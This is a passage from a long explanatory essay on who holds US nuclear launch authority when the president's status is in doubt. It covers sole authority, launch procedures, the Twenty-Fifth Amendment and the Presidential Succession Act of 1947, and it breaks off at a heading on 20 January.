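# Who can order a nuclear launch when the leadership is in doubt

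## How the US system checks who is giving a nuclear order

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. This policy, known as sole authority, covers the whole stockpile of nearly four thousand weapons. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* explains that the president does not need agreement from military leaders or Congress, and that neither can overrule the order. So that the president can give an order at any hour, an officer with a case of strike plans follows the president everywhere, the president has a card of codes to prove identity, and a command center in the Pentagon stands ready to pass the order on.

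This assumes that everyone knows who the president is, which is usually true. But presidents have been shot or put under anesthetic, and in January 2021 the Speaker of the House thought the sitting president unfit to hold launch authority, the power to give a valid order to use nuclear weapons. In such cases, someone has to work out who holds that authority, and may have only minutes to do it. An automated system that checked launch orders would have the same problem.

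### Where sole authority comes from

Presidents did not exercise this control at first. *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study by Knight-Boyle for the Federation of American Scientists, finds that Harry Truman did not issue the order to bomb Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted the directive, which went out in July 1945 with the approval of the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall. That changed on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week and Marshall wrote back that nobody was to release it "without express authority from the President". *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, published on the history site The President and the Bomb, finds this a more persuasive starting point for presidential control than earlier candidates.

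Congress put nuclear weapons in civilian hands with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act let the president direct a new civilian commission to deliver bombs to the armed forces, but it did not require him to approve each use. The bombs of the time had no locks, so whoever had one could set it off. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the military pressed for custody of the bombs. Truman refused, telling Defense Secretary James Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use one. The government still had no settled procedure for ordering a nuclear attack. According to a book extract published by CrimeReads, Army Secretary Kenneth Royall had pointed out that it was unclear who would give the order and through what channels, and had suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might authorize use themselves.

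NSC-30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. It went to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, on 10 September 1948, and the council adopted its conclusions six days later. Most of the paper argues against deciding anything in advance. It warns that any public debate would encourage the Soviet Union and alarm Western Europe, and that "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster". Paragraph 13 therefore leaves the decision to be made "by the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required", and paragraph 14 advises against settling whether or when to use the weapons.

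NSC-30 names an office, the Chief Executive, but has no provision for a holder who is dead or unconscious, or for two people who both claim the title. Officials returned to the subject in June 1952, in a staff study that the State Department later printed in its historical series, FRUS (1952). They considered how the president could best obtain advice before deciding, and they too assumed there would be a president to make the decision.

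Accounts differ on the legal source of the president's power to order a nuclear launch. A 1951 State Department paper based it on statute. The Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Knight-Boyle sees it mainly as a policy tradition, usually justified in law by the commander-in-chief role. The difference matters when the leadership is in doubt, because a power that belongs to the commander in chief should pass with the office to whoever lawfully takes over. If the power is largely policy, presidents can arrange it differently. Several did so during the Cold War through predelegation, giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions.

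The most recent official restatement came in November 2024, when the Defense Department told Congress that "the President remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment". The underlying guidance is now under review. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, described a "relook" at the part that covers the defense secretary's authorities and the responsibilities of the commander of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces from Omaha. Colby announced no change of policy and said the Pentagon would not publish the review, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* reports that the review will inform new presidential guidance and that the law requires the executive branch to give Congress a summary of the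 changes 60 days ahead.

### From warning to launch

Truman took control of the bomb to keep others from using it. The main argument for sole authority today is speed, and the system is designed for it. The political scientist Peter Feaver, who once served on the National Security Council staff, told the Senate in 2017 that in some scenarios the military wakes up the president and in others the president wakes up the military. Planners built the system around a surprise missile attack, in which the military would wake the president.

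Satellites provide the first warning of a missile launch, using infrared sensors that detect the heat of rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to Strategic Command, to the US-Canadian air defense command in Colorado, and to the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, which verifies a presidential order and sends it to the forces. Five ground radar sites can then confirm the missiles in flight, roughly ten minutes after launch. The military wants both kinds of evidence because infrared sensors and radars rely on different physics, which makes a shared error less likely. A president short of time might still decide before the radar data arrives.

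If the warning looks credible, officers convene an emergency conference. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that increasingly senior people join the call until someone brings in the president. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officer would probably skip the intermediate steps. The National Military Command Center calls the White House Military Office, which finds the president and connects the line. The commander of Strategic Command would then probably brief the president on the options. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would advise if someone could reach them and the president asked for their advice.

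Once the president wants to discuss strike options, the call turns into a decision conference, the formal call in which a president hears the options, chooses one and proves identity. The deputy director for operations at the National Military Command Center runs it. (Whether a president has to go through one became a live question in January 2021.)

The president chooses from material in the Presidential Emergency Satchel, known as the "football", an aluminum-plated leather case that weighs about 40 pounds. Specially trained military aides, usually majors or equivalent, take turns carrying it, and a backup satchel goes with the vice president. The satchel holds communications equipment and the "black book" of prepared strikes. Jimmy Carter found the original war plans too dense for a quick decision, and planners condensed them into a format that a military aide to Bill Clinton compared to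 a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can also reject all the prepared options and ask Strategic Command to build a new one. This works for a few weapons, but there would not be time to plan for hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives, partly because lawyers review new plans even in a crisis.

The authentication card, or "biscuit", is reportedly a plastic card about the size of an index card, with a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency produces each day. Some presidents keep it in the satchel and others carry it in a pocket. The president reads out the code so that the command center can check who is on the line. People often call this the president's "nuclear codes", but it does not fire the weapons. The codes that unlock the missiles travel separately, in the message the center sends afterwards.

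That message is the Emergency Action Message, an encrypted order of reportedly about 150 characters. It carries the chosen plan, the launch time, the unlocking codes and a further set of authentication codes. The center could send it within a minute of hearing the president's decision. If an attack destroyed the center, one of the military's airborne command posts could take over.

Launch crews receive the message seconds later, open a safe and compare the message's authentication codes with those on their own sealed card. A submarine launch reportedly requires four officers, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. Land-based missiles can launch in as little as two minutes. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, and each crew "votes" by turning its keys at the set time. Two votes launch the squadron's missiles, even if the other three crews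 refuse. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles in flight.

A missile fired from Russia could reach the US in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the US coast in perhaps half that. Detection, conferencing and transmission would use up part of that time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ronald Reagan put it at six. Jimmy Carter was the first president to join a drill for this situation, a simulated missile attack on 6 October 1977, according to declassified records described in the National Security Archive's *Ivory Item* (2024).

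If a president called unprompted to order a strike, the process would be slower. The steps would be the same, but with no missiles on the way, officers could ask questions. Kehler's own first question, to the operations center, would have been "Why am I being awakened by the president asking about nuclear weapons?" He thought it implausible that senior officers would simply carry out an illegal order. Knight-Boyle agrees that the chance is very low but points out that the safeguard consists of people, who are fallible. The Congressional Research Service is even more guarded, and expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

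### What the public record leaves out

Much of this account rests on retired officials, journalists and a few official handbooks. The format of the card, the length of the launch message and the number of officers a submarine needs all come from unconfirmed reports. The presidential guidance and the details of the strike plans are secret, although Congress receives an unclassified description of the guidance. The rules on predelegation remain heavily classified decades later. The size of the communications network behind the president is also an estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts it at 250 separate systems on land, in the air and in space, but attributes that figure only to "some".

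Some people with experience of the system say the first warning could reach the president as a plain call to a cell phone, but Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a formal procedure exists. The most awkward gap is that the Congressional Research Service briefing goes straight from identifying the president to the launch order and does not cover how the command center would recognize a successor. If written procedures for that exist, they are presumably secret.

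### DEFCON and the National Command Authority

DEFCON, short for defense readiness condition, is a scale of military alertness that runs from 5, normal peacetime readiness, down to 1, the maximum. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2 during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A higher alert level shortens the time that forces need to carry out an order, but it does not authorize anyone to fire a nuclear weapon. An official who can raise the alert level does not gain launch authority by doing so.

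The National Command Authority is an older Pentagon term for the president and the secretary of defense, or their deputies and successors, as the source of military orders. It covers military orders in general, including ordinary troop movements. Because the term names both officials, it can suggest that the secretary has a vote on nuclear use or could stand in for a missing president. The president has sole authority to order nuclear use, so the secretary has no vote. The phrase "deputies and successors" doesn't settle who would stand in for the president, since someone still has to establish who the successor is.

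### Authentication and entitlement

A correct code shows the command center that the caller has the president's card. Knight-Boyle writes that the code confirms that the caller is the president "and therefore has the authority" to order a strike. That statement makes two separate claims, although the difference doesn't matter on an ordinary day. Authentication is checking that the person giving an order is who they claim to be. Entitlement is the legal right to give the order, and no code can prove it, because a person can lose the office without losing the card.

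A person can have the authority to order a launch without being able to authenticate the order, and the reverse is also possible. Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid the card for months while in office, so he was entitled to give an order but could not have authenticated it in the normal way. A vice president who had just succeeded a dead president could be in the same position. If a president's powers passed to the vice president an hour ago and the president disputes it, the president's card still works unless somebody has already cancelled the code, and the voice is still the president's. The president's order would pass every check the center can make, even though it is invalid.

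Launch crews could not tell whether the person who gave the order had the right to the office. Their codes show that the message came from a proper command center, and officers in an underground launch post have almost no other information. Feaver told the Senate that crews presume orders arriving through the chain of command are legal. Any doubt about the caller's right to the office has to be raised earlier, by the few people on the call: the duty officer at the National Military Command Center, the commander of Strategic Command and any advisers who have joined. The White House Military Office also matters because it decides whom to fetch when the command center asks for the president. These people would presumably learn of a change in the presidency from the White House, from one another or from the news.

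Military law gives officers a standard for obeying orders but doesn't tell them how to apply it. Kehler has written that service members must follow orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority". Most of the argument about refusing a nuclear order is about legality, meaning whether a strike would be necessary and proportionate and would distinguish soldiers from civilians. Much less attention goes to whether the order has come from competent authority. An officer who wrongly disobeys a lawful order in wartime can face the death penalty, so officers have an incentive to keep discussing an order rather than refuse it. Discussion may well shrink the target list, but it cannot settle whether the caller still holds the office, especially if the caller is the person they consult.

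These checks reflect what Feaver calls the always/never problem: nuclear weapons should always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise, but measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. Locks and two-officer crews serve "never". The voting rule for missile squadrons is a compromise between the two aims. A launch takes two votes, so a squadron could still launch if an enemy destroyed three of its five crews, but a rogue crew acting alone would be one vote short.

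The same conflict applies to entitlement, where no such number is public. If the command center insisted on hearing from the vice president and the cabinet before it accepted that a caller was president, an attack that killed or scattered them would leave nobody able to order a response. If it accepted the card alone, a thief could get through, and so could a president who had lost the office that morning. The officers on the call need some way to know who is legally exercising the president's powers at that moment. Until 1967, the Constitution did not spell out a procedure for a president who was alive but disabled.

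## When the president is disabled: the Twenty-Fifth Amendment

The original Constitution provided that on a president's death, resignation, removal or "inability", "the same" would pass to the vice president. It did not define inability, say who would decide when it existed, or make clear whether "the same" meant the office or only its powers. When William Henry Harrison died in 1841, John Tyler insisted that he had become president outright, which settled the last question for deaths. John Feerick, a lawyer who helped draft the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, explains in the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment* (2025) that this precedent made disability harder to deal with. After James Garfield was shot in 1881, Vice President Chester Arthur did not take over, partly because he feared that doing so would permanently remove Garfield from office.

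Dwight Eisenhower, who had three serious illnesses in office, made a private letter agreement with Vice President Richard Nixon in 1958. It let Nixon take over if Eisenhower declared himself unable to serve. If Eisenhower could not make that declaration, Nixon could decide alone to take over, after whatever consultation he thought appropriate. Eisenhower would decide for himself when to return.

The amendment, ratified in February 1967, kept parts of this scheme and added checks. Its drafters deliberately left inability undefined, and they had nuclear war in mind. Senator Birch Bayh, the main author, spoke of a president "who was unconscious for 30 minutes when missiles were flying toward this country". Bayh told the Senate that such a disability would be short but its consequences severe.

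### When launch authority moves

If the president dies, resigns or is removed through impeachment, the vice president automatically becomes president under Section 1. The Justice Department's *Operation of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Respecting Presidential Succession* (1985) concludes that the new president should take the oath promptly but does not need it to assume the office. Launch authority therefore passes to the vice president at the moment of the president's death, even if the vice president has not heard the news.

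Sections 3 and 4 of the amendment cover a president who is unable to do the job. The president stays in office, but the vice president exercises the powers of the office as acting president. Those powers include launch authority, so until the transfer ends, the acting president can lawfully order a launch and the president cannot. People usually sum up launch policy as "only the president", which doesn't quite fit this case.

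Under Section 3, the president transfers power by writing to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who presides when the vice president is absent. The president takes the powers back with a second letter. The Justice Department thinks a transfer takes effect when the letter is sent, because waiting for it to arrive would serve no purpose and could cause delay in an emergency. It admits that the point is "not free from doubt". In *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, a Congressional Research Service report, Neale (2018) reads the text as suggesting that the two congressional officers must receive the letter first. The letter would normally arrive within a few minutes, but a launch decision could come up in that time.

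Neither of those officers works in the Pentagon, and the amendment does not require anyone to tell the National Military Command Center. Cheney, Lippman and Toosi (2020) reported in Politico's *Donald Trump's coronavirus infection highlights gaps in 25th Amendment* that the Pentagon has no formal role in a transfer. An acting president would at least have the equipment, because the vice president has a backup satchel.

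A president cannot avoid the amendment's procedure by asking the vice president to handle nuclear matters temporarily. The Justice Department's *Presidential Succession and Delegation in Case of Disability* (1981), written four days after a gunman shot Ronald Reagan, lists the powers of the commander in chief among those a president cannot delegate. The opinion does allow a president to make arrangements with civilian and military subordinates so that the chain of command works quickly in a crisis, but it does not specify how far such arrangements can go.

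### The four voluntary transfers

Presidents have used Section 3 four times, always for a procedure on the colon. The longest transfer was Reagan's, in July 1985, when surgeons removed a cancerous polyp. Reagan sent the letter transferring his powers at 11:28 a.m. and the letter reclaiming them at 7:22 p.m., so Vice President George H. W. Bush held them for almost eight hours. George W. Bush transferred his powers to Dick Cheney for a little over two hours in June 2002 and again in July 2007. On 19 November 2021, Joe Biden transferred his to Kamala Harris for 85 minutes.

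Only the 1985 transfer is disputed. Reagan wrote in his letter that he did not believe the drafters meant the amendment for such a brief incapacity, and that he was handing over power under a long-standing arrangement with Bush. According to Neale, Reagan's counsel later explained that the president did not want to bind his successors over what he saw as a minor procedure. But Reagan took every step that Section 3 requires, and Bayh later said that "there was no other way it could have been done".

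On launch authority, Bayh must be right. If the president cannot delegate the powers of the commander in chief, a private arrangement could not have given them to Vice President Bush. Either Reagan used Section 3 while denying it, or nobody could lawfully have ordered a launch while he was unconscious. George W. Bush's letters avoided the problem by citing Section 3.

Presidents also decide alone when they are fit to return. In 2002 Bush woke at 7:31 a.m., and his doctor had him wait until 9:24 in case the sedative had aftereffects. In 1985 the chief of staff and the White House counsel went to Reagan's hospital room and asked whether he felt well enough. A commentary on the History News Network's *Presidency* objects that signing a letter in a recovery room does not prove considered judgment. Neale finds that the drafters did not intend the vice president and cabinet to contest a return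 under Section 3, because presidents who feared losing their powers would never transfer them temporarily. As a result, a president who is still groggy can regain launch authority.

### A contested case by the clock

Section 4, which nobody has ever used, is for a president who cannot or will not step aside. To invoke it, the vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments must send Congress a written declaration that the president is unable to do the job. There are 15 departments, so at least eight of their heads must join the vice president. Congress could by law give the department heads' role to another body but never has.

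The declaration immediately makes the vice president acting president, with the authority to order a nuclear launch. In the Justice Department's view, the nine need only agree in some reliable way and direct that their names be put on the document, so they do not have to meet or sign it themselves. They could presumably do this by telephone.

The president can answer at any time with a written denial. The vice president and a majority of the secretaries then have four days to renew their declaration. If they do not, the president gets the powers back. If they do, Congress must assemble within 48 hours, unless it is in session, and has 21 days to decide. The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of each house finds the president unable to carry out the duties of the office. Scholars disagree about who is in charge between the denial and the renewal, so the table has a column for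 each reading.

| Stage | Time allowed | Launch authority if the vice president stays in charge after a denial | Launch authority if the president returns at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any declaration | No limit | President | President |
| Vice president and at least eight secretaries send a declaration | Takes effect at once | Vice president | Vice president |
| President sends a denial | Four days for a reply | Vice president | President |
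| Nobody renews the declaration | After the four days | President | President |
| Vice president and majority renew it | Within the four days | Vice president | Presumably the vice president again |
| Congress assembles and debates | 48 hours, then 21 days | Vice president | Presumably the vice president |
| Two-thirds of both houses find the president unable | Within the 21 days | Vice president | Vice president |
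| Either house falls short, or time runs out | By the end of the 21 days | President | President |

Gustafson (2009), in *Presidential Inability and Subjective Meaning*, adds up the time limits and finds that a vice president could hold power for as long as 27 days after the president's denial without Congress ever agreeing. Gustafson argues from this that the vote in Congress is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a vice president acting in bad faith could achieve the purpose of the takeover before the vote. This argument is hard to answer in the case of nuclear weapons, because Congress could not undo a launch ordered before it restored the president.

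A president who loses the vote in Congress can send new denials as often as he likes, although Bayh expected that repeated appeals would make Congress doubt the president's mind even more.

The two-thirds rule favors a president who fights back. In *Section Four of the Twenty-fifth Amendment*, the constitutional scholar Brian Kalt observes that the procedure makes it easy to take power from a president who cannot object and hard to take it from one who does. He expects it to be used in only four situations, including when a president is arguably unable to serve and "definitely about to do something irreversibly catastrophic".

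An unprovoked nuclear order would be the obvious example, and the two-thirds rule would matter less than how quickly officials could take the first step. If officers at the command center slowed the order with questions, nine officials might have time to act. They would also need to believe that the president was unable to do the job, not merely wrong. Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026), which draws on a guide by a Yale Law School clinic, argues that a vice president and cabinet can infer a medical inability from a pattern of erratic conduct, without a diagnosis. But it rules out using Section 4 for policy disputes, and it treats a president set on an act of war that the cabinet strongly opposes as a difficult case. It expects the vice president and secretaries to start, in that case, by privately threatening the president with Section 4.

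### Who is in charge during the four days

Section 4 provides that a president who sends a denial of disability "shall resume the powers and duties of his office unless" the vice president and most of the cabinet secretaries object within four days. In a 2003 law journal article that Gustafson disputes, Gregory Jacob took this to mean that the president regains those powers as soon as he sends the denial and loses them again if there is an objection.

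Most specialists read "unless" to mean that the president returns to power only if four days pass without an objection. The end of the section supports this reading. It says that if Congress finds the president unable, the vice president is to "continue" as acting president, which suggests that the vice president has held power in the meantime.

The drafting record supports leaving the vice president in charge during the four days more clearly than the text does. Gustafson cites the Senate committee's report and statements by Bayh and by Representative Emanuel Celler, the amendment's sponsor in the House. The drafters did not want power to pass back and forth while the president's capacity was in doubt. Feerick's Heritage Foundation essay describes the four days as a waiting period with the president out of power. The Senate had wanted seven days and the House two. Kalt, in remarks quoted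 by Hot Air (2018), says that leaving the vice president in charge is the best reading and the clear message of the drafting history, but he concedes that the text is ambiguous and that commentators often get it wrong.

The wait can be shorter if the vice president agrees that the president has recovered. Goldstein (2020), in *Planning for Presidential Continuity*, finds clear support for this in the record but is unsure whether the secretaries could end the wait without the vice president. Kalt, in the chapter *Other Questions* of his book *Unable*, considers the agreement of either enough. His view makes practical sense, since a renewed declaration of disability needs both.

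The law is therefore fairly clear to people who have studied it, but the officers on a launch call may not have. Even government publications differ on when the president's powers return. The Reagan Library, part of the National Archives, describes them as returning after the four days have passed. According to the summary of Neale's report, the president resumes office on sending the denial and the vice president can contest it afterwards, but according to the body of the report, the president resumes office only if nobody objects in time. A duty officer who had read only the summary would take the order from the wrong person. Kalt has warned that the president and vice president might both claim the office during these four days, according to BloombergQuint's *The Useless Way to Remove a President* (2017).

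### Acting secretaries and dismissals

If Jacob were right, a president could also use those four days to dismiss the secretaries before they renewed their declaration. On the usual reading, the acting president holds the power of dismissal by then, so the danger is that the president hears what the cabinet is discussing and dismisses the secretaries before they act.

Woodrow Wilson set a loose precedent when, disabled by a stroke, he fired his secretary of state for calling cabinet meetings. Senator Robert Kennedy feared a more serious conflict once a formal procedure existed. A president cannot fire the vice president, but could fire enough secretaries to leave it unclear whose votes counted. Hot Air's *Can Trump be stopped?* (2021) argues that the vice president and secretaries could prevent this by sending their declaration within minutes, before the president had time to act.

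Dismissing cabinet secretaries would achieve less if the deputies who replace them as acting secretaries could vote. Kennedy told the Senate that deputies would become acting heads of their departments, and a House committee report supports counting them. Feerick thinks they can and should take part. The Justice Department was more cautious in 1985 because it also found a remark by Bayh suggesting they could not vote. The objection, according to its 1981 opinion, is that people whom the president personally chose for the cabinet should make this decision, since they know the president well and are of roughly equal rank. Both opinions recommend gathering enough names to satisfy any definition of who can vote. That is sensible during a long illness but would be hard to do during a missile attack.

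White House lawyers have written contingency plans for presidential disability since the 1980s. Goldstein examined the versions from the Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton administrations and found mistakes in them. The plans are unclear about which officials take part in declaring a president disabled, although the amendment's drafters meant only the heads of the departments that Congress lists by statute. They also cast doubt on whether the amendment covers a healthy president who cannot be reached, which Goldstein says it does. On 11 September 2001, George W. Bush could not communicate reliably from Air Force One. A healthy president in that position may be unable to give a launch order.

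### When the vice president cannot act

Nobody can invoke Section 4 without the vice president, and under Section 3 the president can transfer power only to the vice president. The vice presidency has been vacant for only about six months in total since 1967, so a vacancy is less of a worry. A sick vice president is a harder problem because there is no procedure for declaring a vice president disabled. The Succession Act of 1947 lists who comes next but does not name anyone to decide that both the president and the vice president are unable to serve.

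The drafters knowingly left this gap because they expected a more complete amendment to fail. It became a practical concern in October 2020, when Donald Trump was in the hospital with Covid-19 and Vice President Mike Pence might have caught it too. The political scientist Norman Ornstein told Politico that the uncertainty could in theory lead to a fight among those in line for the presidency. A Fordham University law clinic wants Congress to create matching procedures for when the vice president is disabled and for when the president and vice president are disabled together, according to Fordham Law's *How to Improve Presidential Succession*.

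### Before anyone signs

When a president loses consciousness without warning, launch authority stays with the president, who cannot use it, until nine other people have acted. Until then, the vice president has no more right to order a launch than on any other day. The president can no longer delegate anything, because the 1981 opinion holds that delegation requires a conscious decision. A surprise attack might not leave time to reach all nine. Sunstein recalls in *The 25th Amendment* that, as a young Justice Department lawyer, he typed the transfer papers himself on the day Reagan was shot, but nobody signed them.

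The Fordham clinic proposes that the president sign a declaration of inability in advance under Section 3. In an emergency that left no time to consult the cabinet, the vice president could then start a transfer alone, which now takes nine people. Feerick notes in his Heritage Foundation essay that a declaration of voluntary transfer can specify the circumstances in which it takes effect, and the Justice Department agrees that a president could write one before planned surgery. The clinic would extend this to emergencies.

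Feerick asks who would judge that the conditions had been met, and what would happen if the president disagreed. The difficult cases are those in which the president is conscious and able to object, but has had a small stroke or a bad reaction to a drug, or is less coherent than usual. The 1981 opinion discussed a similar device, a delegation that would take effect when the president's doctor certified incapacity. It said this might be possible but warned against using it to defeat the intent of the amendment's own procedures, which was partly to require a vice president to get the cabinet's agreement. An advance declaration that bypassed the cabinet would come close to restoring the Eisenhower letter, and Nixon himself later wrote that such agreements depended on the parties' willingness to keep them.

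An advantage of the proposal is that a mistake would be easy to correct, because the transfer would fall under Section 3 and a president who woke up could end it with a letter, without waiting four days. But a president who woke up confused could do the same, and the vice president and cabinet would presumably have to begin again under Section 4. The command center would also need to know that the declaration existed and what conditions it set. If the president then called and denied that those conditions had been met, two people would be claiming launch authority, and the four-day rule would not settle which one the officers should obey.

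## When both the president and vice president are gone: the Succession Act of 1947

The Twenty-Fifth Amendment transfers power only between a president and a vice president. If neither can serve, ordinary law passed by Congress determines who becomes acting president and receives launch authority. The current law, the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, puts the Speaker of the House first, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the heads of the 15 executive departments. The department heads begin with the secretaries of state, treasury and defense and the attorney general, and end with the secretary of homeland security.

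The country has never lost a president and a vice president at once, so nobody has had to use the act.

### Three succession laws

The Constitution lets Congress declare "what Officer shall then act as President" when both offices are empty or both holders are disabled. Congress first did so in 1792, choosing the president pro tempore of the Senate, followed by the speaker of the House. Alexander Hamilton's allies wanted to keep his rival Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, out of the line.

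By the 1880s, the drawbacks of placing congressional leaders next in line were clear. In 1868 Benjamin Wade, the president pro tempore of the Senate, had voted to convict President Andrew Johnson in an impeachment trial that could have made Wade president. James Garfield's death in 1881 left Chester Arthur without a vice president, and Grover Cleveland's vice president died four years later. Both times Congress was out of session and had not elected its leaders, so nobody was next in line (Goldstein, 2022, *History of the Legislative Succession Provisions in the Presidential Succession Act*).

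The 1886 Act removed the congressional leaders from the line of succession and put the secretary of state next after the vice president, followed by six other cabinet members. When Secretary of State Alexander Haig placed himself next after the vice president in 1981, his order matched this law, which had been repealed in 1947.

Harry Truman pushed to return the speaker of the House to the line of succession. When he became president in April 1945, he had no vice president, so the secretary of state he appointed would be next in line. Truman thought no president in a democracy should be able to choose his own successor, and that the speaker was closer to the people. He still supported the change after Republicans won Congress in 1946, although it would now put a Republican next in line. In the Senate, all 47 Republicans who voted supported the bill, and 35 of 38 Democrats opposed it.

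| | 1792 Act | 1886 Act | 1947 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next after the vice president | President pro tempore, then speaker | Secretary of state, then six other cabinet members | Speaker, president pro tempore, then the cabinet |
| Special election | Yes, unless late in the term | Congress could call one | None |
| Successor must give up existing post | No | No | Yes |
| Congressional leaders can displace a cabinet member who is acting president | No cabinet members in line | No | Yes |
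| Senate confirmation of cabinet successors | No cabinet members in line | For the post of department head | Required, but the act does not specify for which post |

### Whether a speaker is an "officer"

James Madison argued in 1792 that congressional leaders were not "officers" in the constitutional sense and so could not succeed to the presidency. Amar and Amar (1995) develop his argument in detail in *Is the Presidential Succession Law Constitutional?*. The Constitution bars members of Congress from holding "any Office under the United States", which suggests that officers belong to the executive and judicial branches. Earlier drafts of the succession clause referred to officers "of the United States", but a committee with authority only over style cut those words. The Amars also object that the House brings impeachments and the Senate tries them, so legislators would be judging a case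 that could make their own leader president. Benjamin Wade, the Senate's president pro tempore and next in line, had apparently already picked a cabinet when he voted in Andrew Johnson's impeachment trial in 1868.

The Amars admit that the wording alone does not settle the matter, because Article I has the House choose "their Speaker and other Officers", which implies that the Speaker is an officer. But they argue that if "officer" had its broadest meaning, it would also cover state officials, and Congress could put the governor of Virginia next in line.

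Defenders of the act also have a textual argument. In Senate testimony quoted in *Presidential Succession* (Neale 2020), the law professor Howard Wasserman suggested that the drafters may have left "officer" unqualified on purpose, to cover anyone the Constitution gives that title. In 1947 supporters cited *Lamar v. United States*, a 1916 Supreme Court case that treated a House member as an officer of the government, but it is weak support because it concerned a law against impersonating officials. Historical practice is stronger support. George Washington signed the 1792 Act, and by Goldstein's count congressional leaders were in the line of succession for 169 of the 230 years up to 2022. Another law professor, John Manning, thought the Amars' argument too weak to overcome the usual presumption that an act of Congress is valid.

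In *Trump v. Anderson, Professor Akhil Reed Amar, and the Constitutionality*, a contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy who once sided with the Amars now argues that the founders did not regard the presidency as an "office under the United States." If so, the ban on members of Congress holding such offices does not prevent a speaker from acting as president.

The drafting history favors the Amars' reading of the text, but a duty officer at the command center cannot strike down a statute and would presumably start from the list in the act. A secretary of state could still make a respectable claim to launch authority, even if everyone agreed about who was dead. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Yes, the Presidential Succession Act is Constitutional* warns of this kind of crisis if the Amars are right. A court might not resolve it. Steven Calabresi, who agreed with the Amars in 1995, considered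 the issue a political question that judges could not decide, according to Baker (2003), in *Prepared Statement of M. Miller Baker*.

### Resigning first

A vice president who temporarily acts as president remains vice president. But a speaker must resign both the speakership and the House seat before acting as president, and a president pro tempore must likewise resign that post and the Senate seat. For a department head, taking the presidential oath counts as resignation.

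The Constitution bars anyone from serving in Congress and the executive branch at once, which explains why the act requires legislators to resign before acting as president. No similar ban explains why department heads must give up their posts, since one person can hold two executive posts. Baker thinks the requirement for department heads is probably unconstitutional. Madison believed that successors had to keep their original post, because it was what qualified them to act as president. On that view a speaker could never succeed, because a speaker who resigned would no longer be an officer and one who stayed in Congress would violate the ban.

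The act gives everyone in the line of succession a reason to hesitate. Suppose the vice presidency is vacant and the president needs an operation. The speaker or the president pro tempore would have to resign from Congress to cover a few hours. If both declined, the secretary of state could step in, but would then need a new nomination and Senate vote to return to the State Department. Baker's example is Strom Thurmond, who was president pro tempore in early 2001 at the age of 98. The Senate was evenly divided, and Thurmond's resignation would have let a Democratic governor choose his replacement and so give Democrats the majority. While potential successors decide, there may be nobody who can lawfully order a launch.

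### Displacing an acting president

A department head who takes over can normally serve out the presidential term, "but not after a qualified and prior-entitled individual is able to act", according to the U.S. Code's *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024). The act excludes higher-ranking department heads, so this phrase refers to the speaker and the president pro tempore. On the usual reading, either leader can displace the department head, even if that leader was elected after the department head took over or had first declined the job. The summary of Neale's 2020 report describes anyone higher in the line as able to displace an acting president, but a higher-ranking department head cannot displace a lower-ranking one.

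The case for the clause follows from Truman's principle that an elected official should be in charge. Under that principle, a department head should serve only until Congress can supply an elected official. The clause also covers a speaker who was alive but unreachable for a few hours.

One objection to displacement is constitutional. The Constitution says a successor acts "until the Disability be removed, or a President shall be elected", and the arrival of a new speaker meets neither condition. Senator George Hoar, who wrote the 1886 Act, considered displacement unconstitutional. Another objection is that a House majority could control an acting president by threatening to elect a new speaker as a replacement. This second objection is stronger for nuclear command, because a vote in one house of Congress could open the way for launch authority to change hands when nobody had died, fallen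 ill or signed a declaration of inability.

The clause cannot be used to displace a president pro tempore. If the House has no speaker when the vacancy occurs, the president pro tempore takes over and can stay for the rest of the term, even if the House elects a speaker the next day. The House had no speaker for three weeks in October 2023.

### Acting secretaries

The 1886 Act covered only department heads whom the Senate had confirmed for that job. The 1947 Act refers more loosely to officers appointed with the Senate's consent. An under secretary of state has such an appointment, and may be acting secretary when the president and vice president are gone.

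The Continuity of Government Commission, a private body that two Washington think tanks set up in 2002, concluded that the text does put acting secretaries in the line of succession. Its members had spoken to acting secretaries who believed they were included. The commission's *Preserving Our Institutions* (2009) acknowledges that others dispute this reading, and recommends changing the law. The dissenters have a fair point, because the act lists "Secretary of State" and an acting secretary does not hold that office. If acting secretaries are included, a little-known deputy serving as acting secretary of state would come before the confirmed secretaries of the treasury and defense. Each department also has its own internal line of succession, so if a secretary died, a deputy could immediately have a claim to the presidency.

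These are some of the same officials whose vote on a president's inability is uncertain. But Congress could not add to the confusion by confirming new department heads after an attack, because the act accepts only those appointed before the president pro tempore died or became unavailable.

### No president at noon on 20 January

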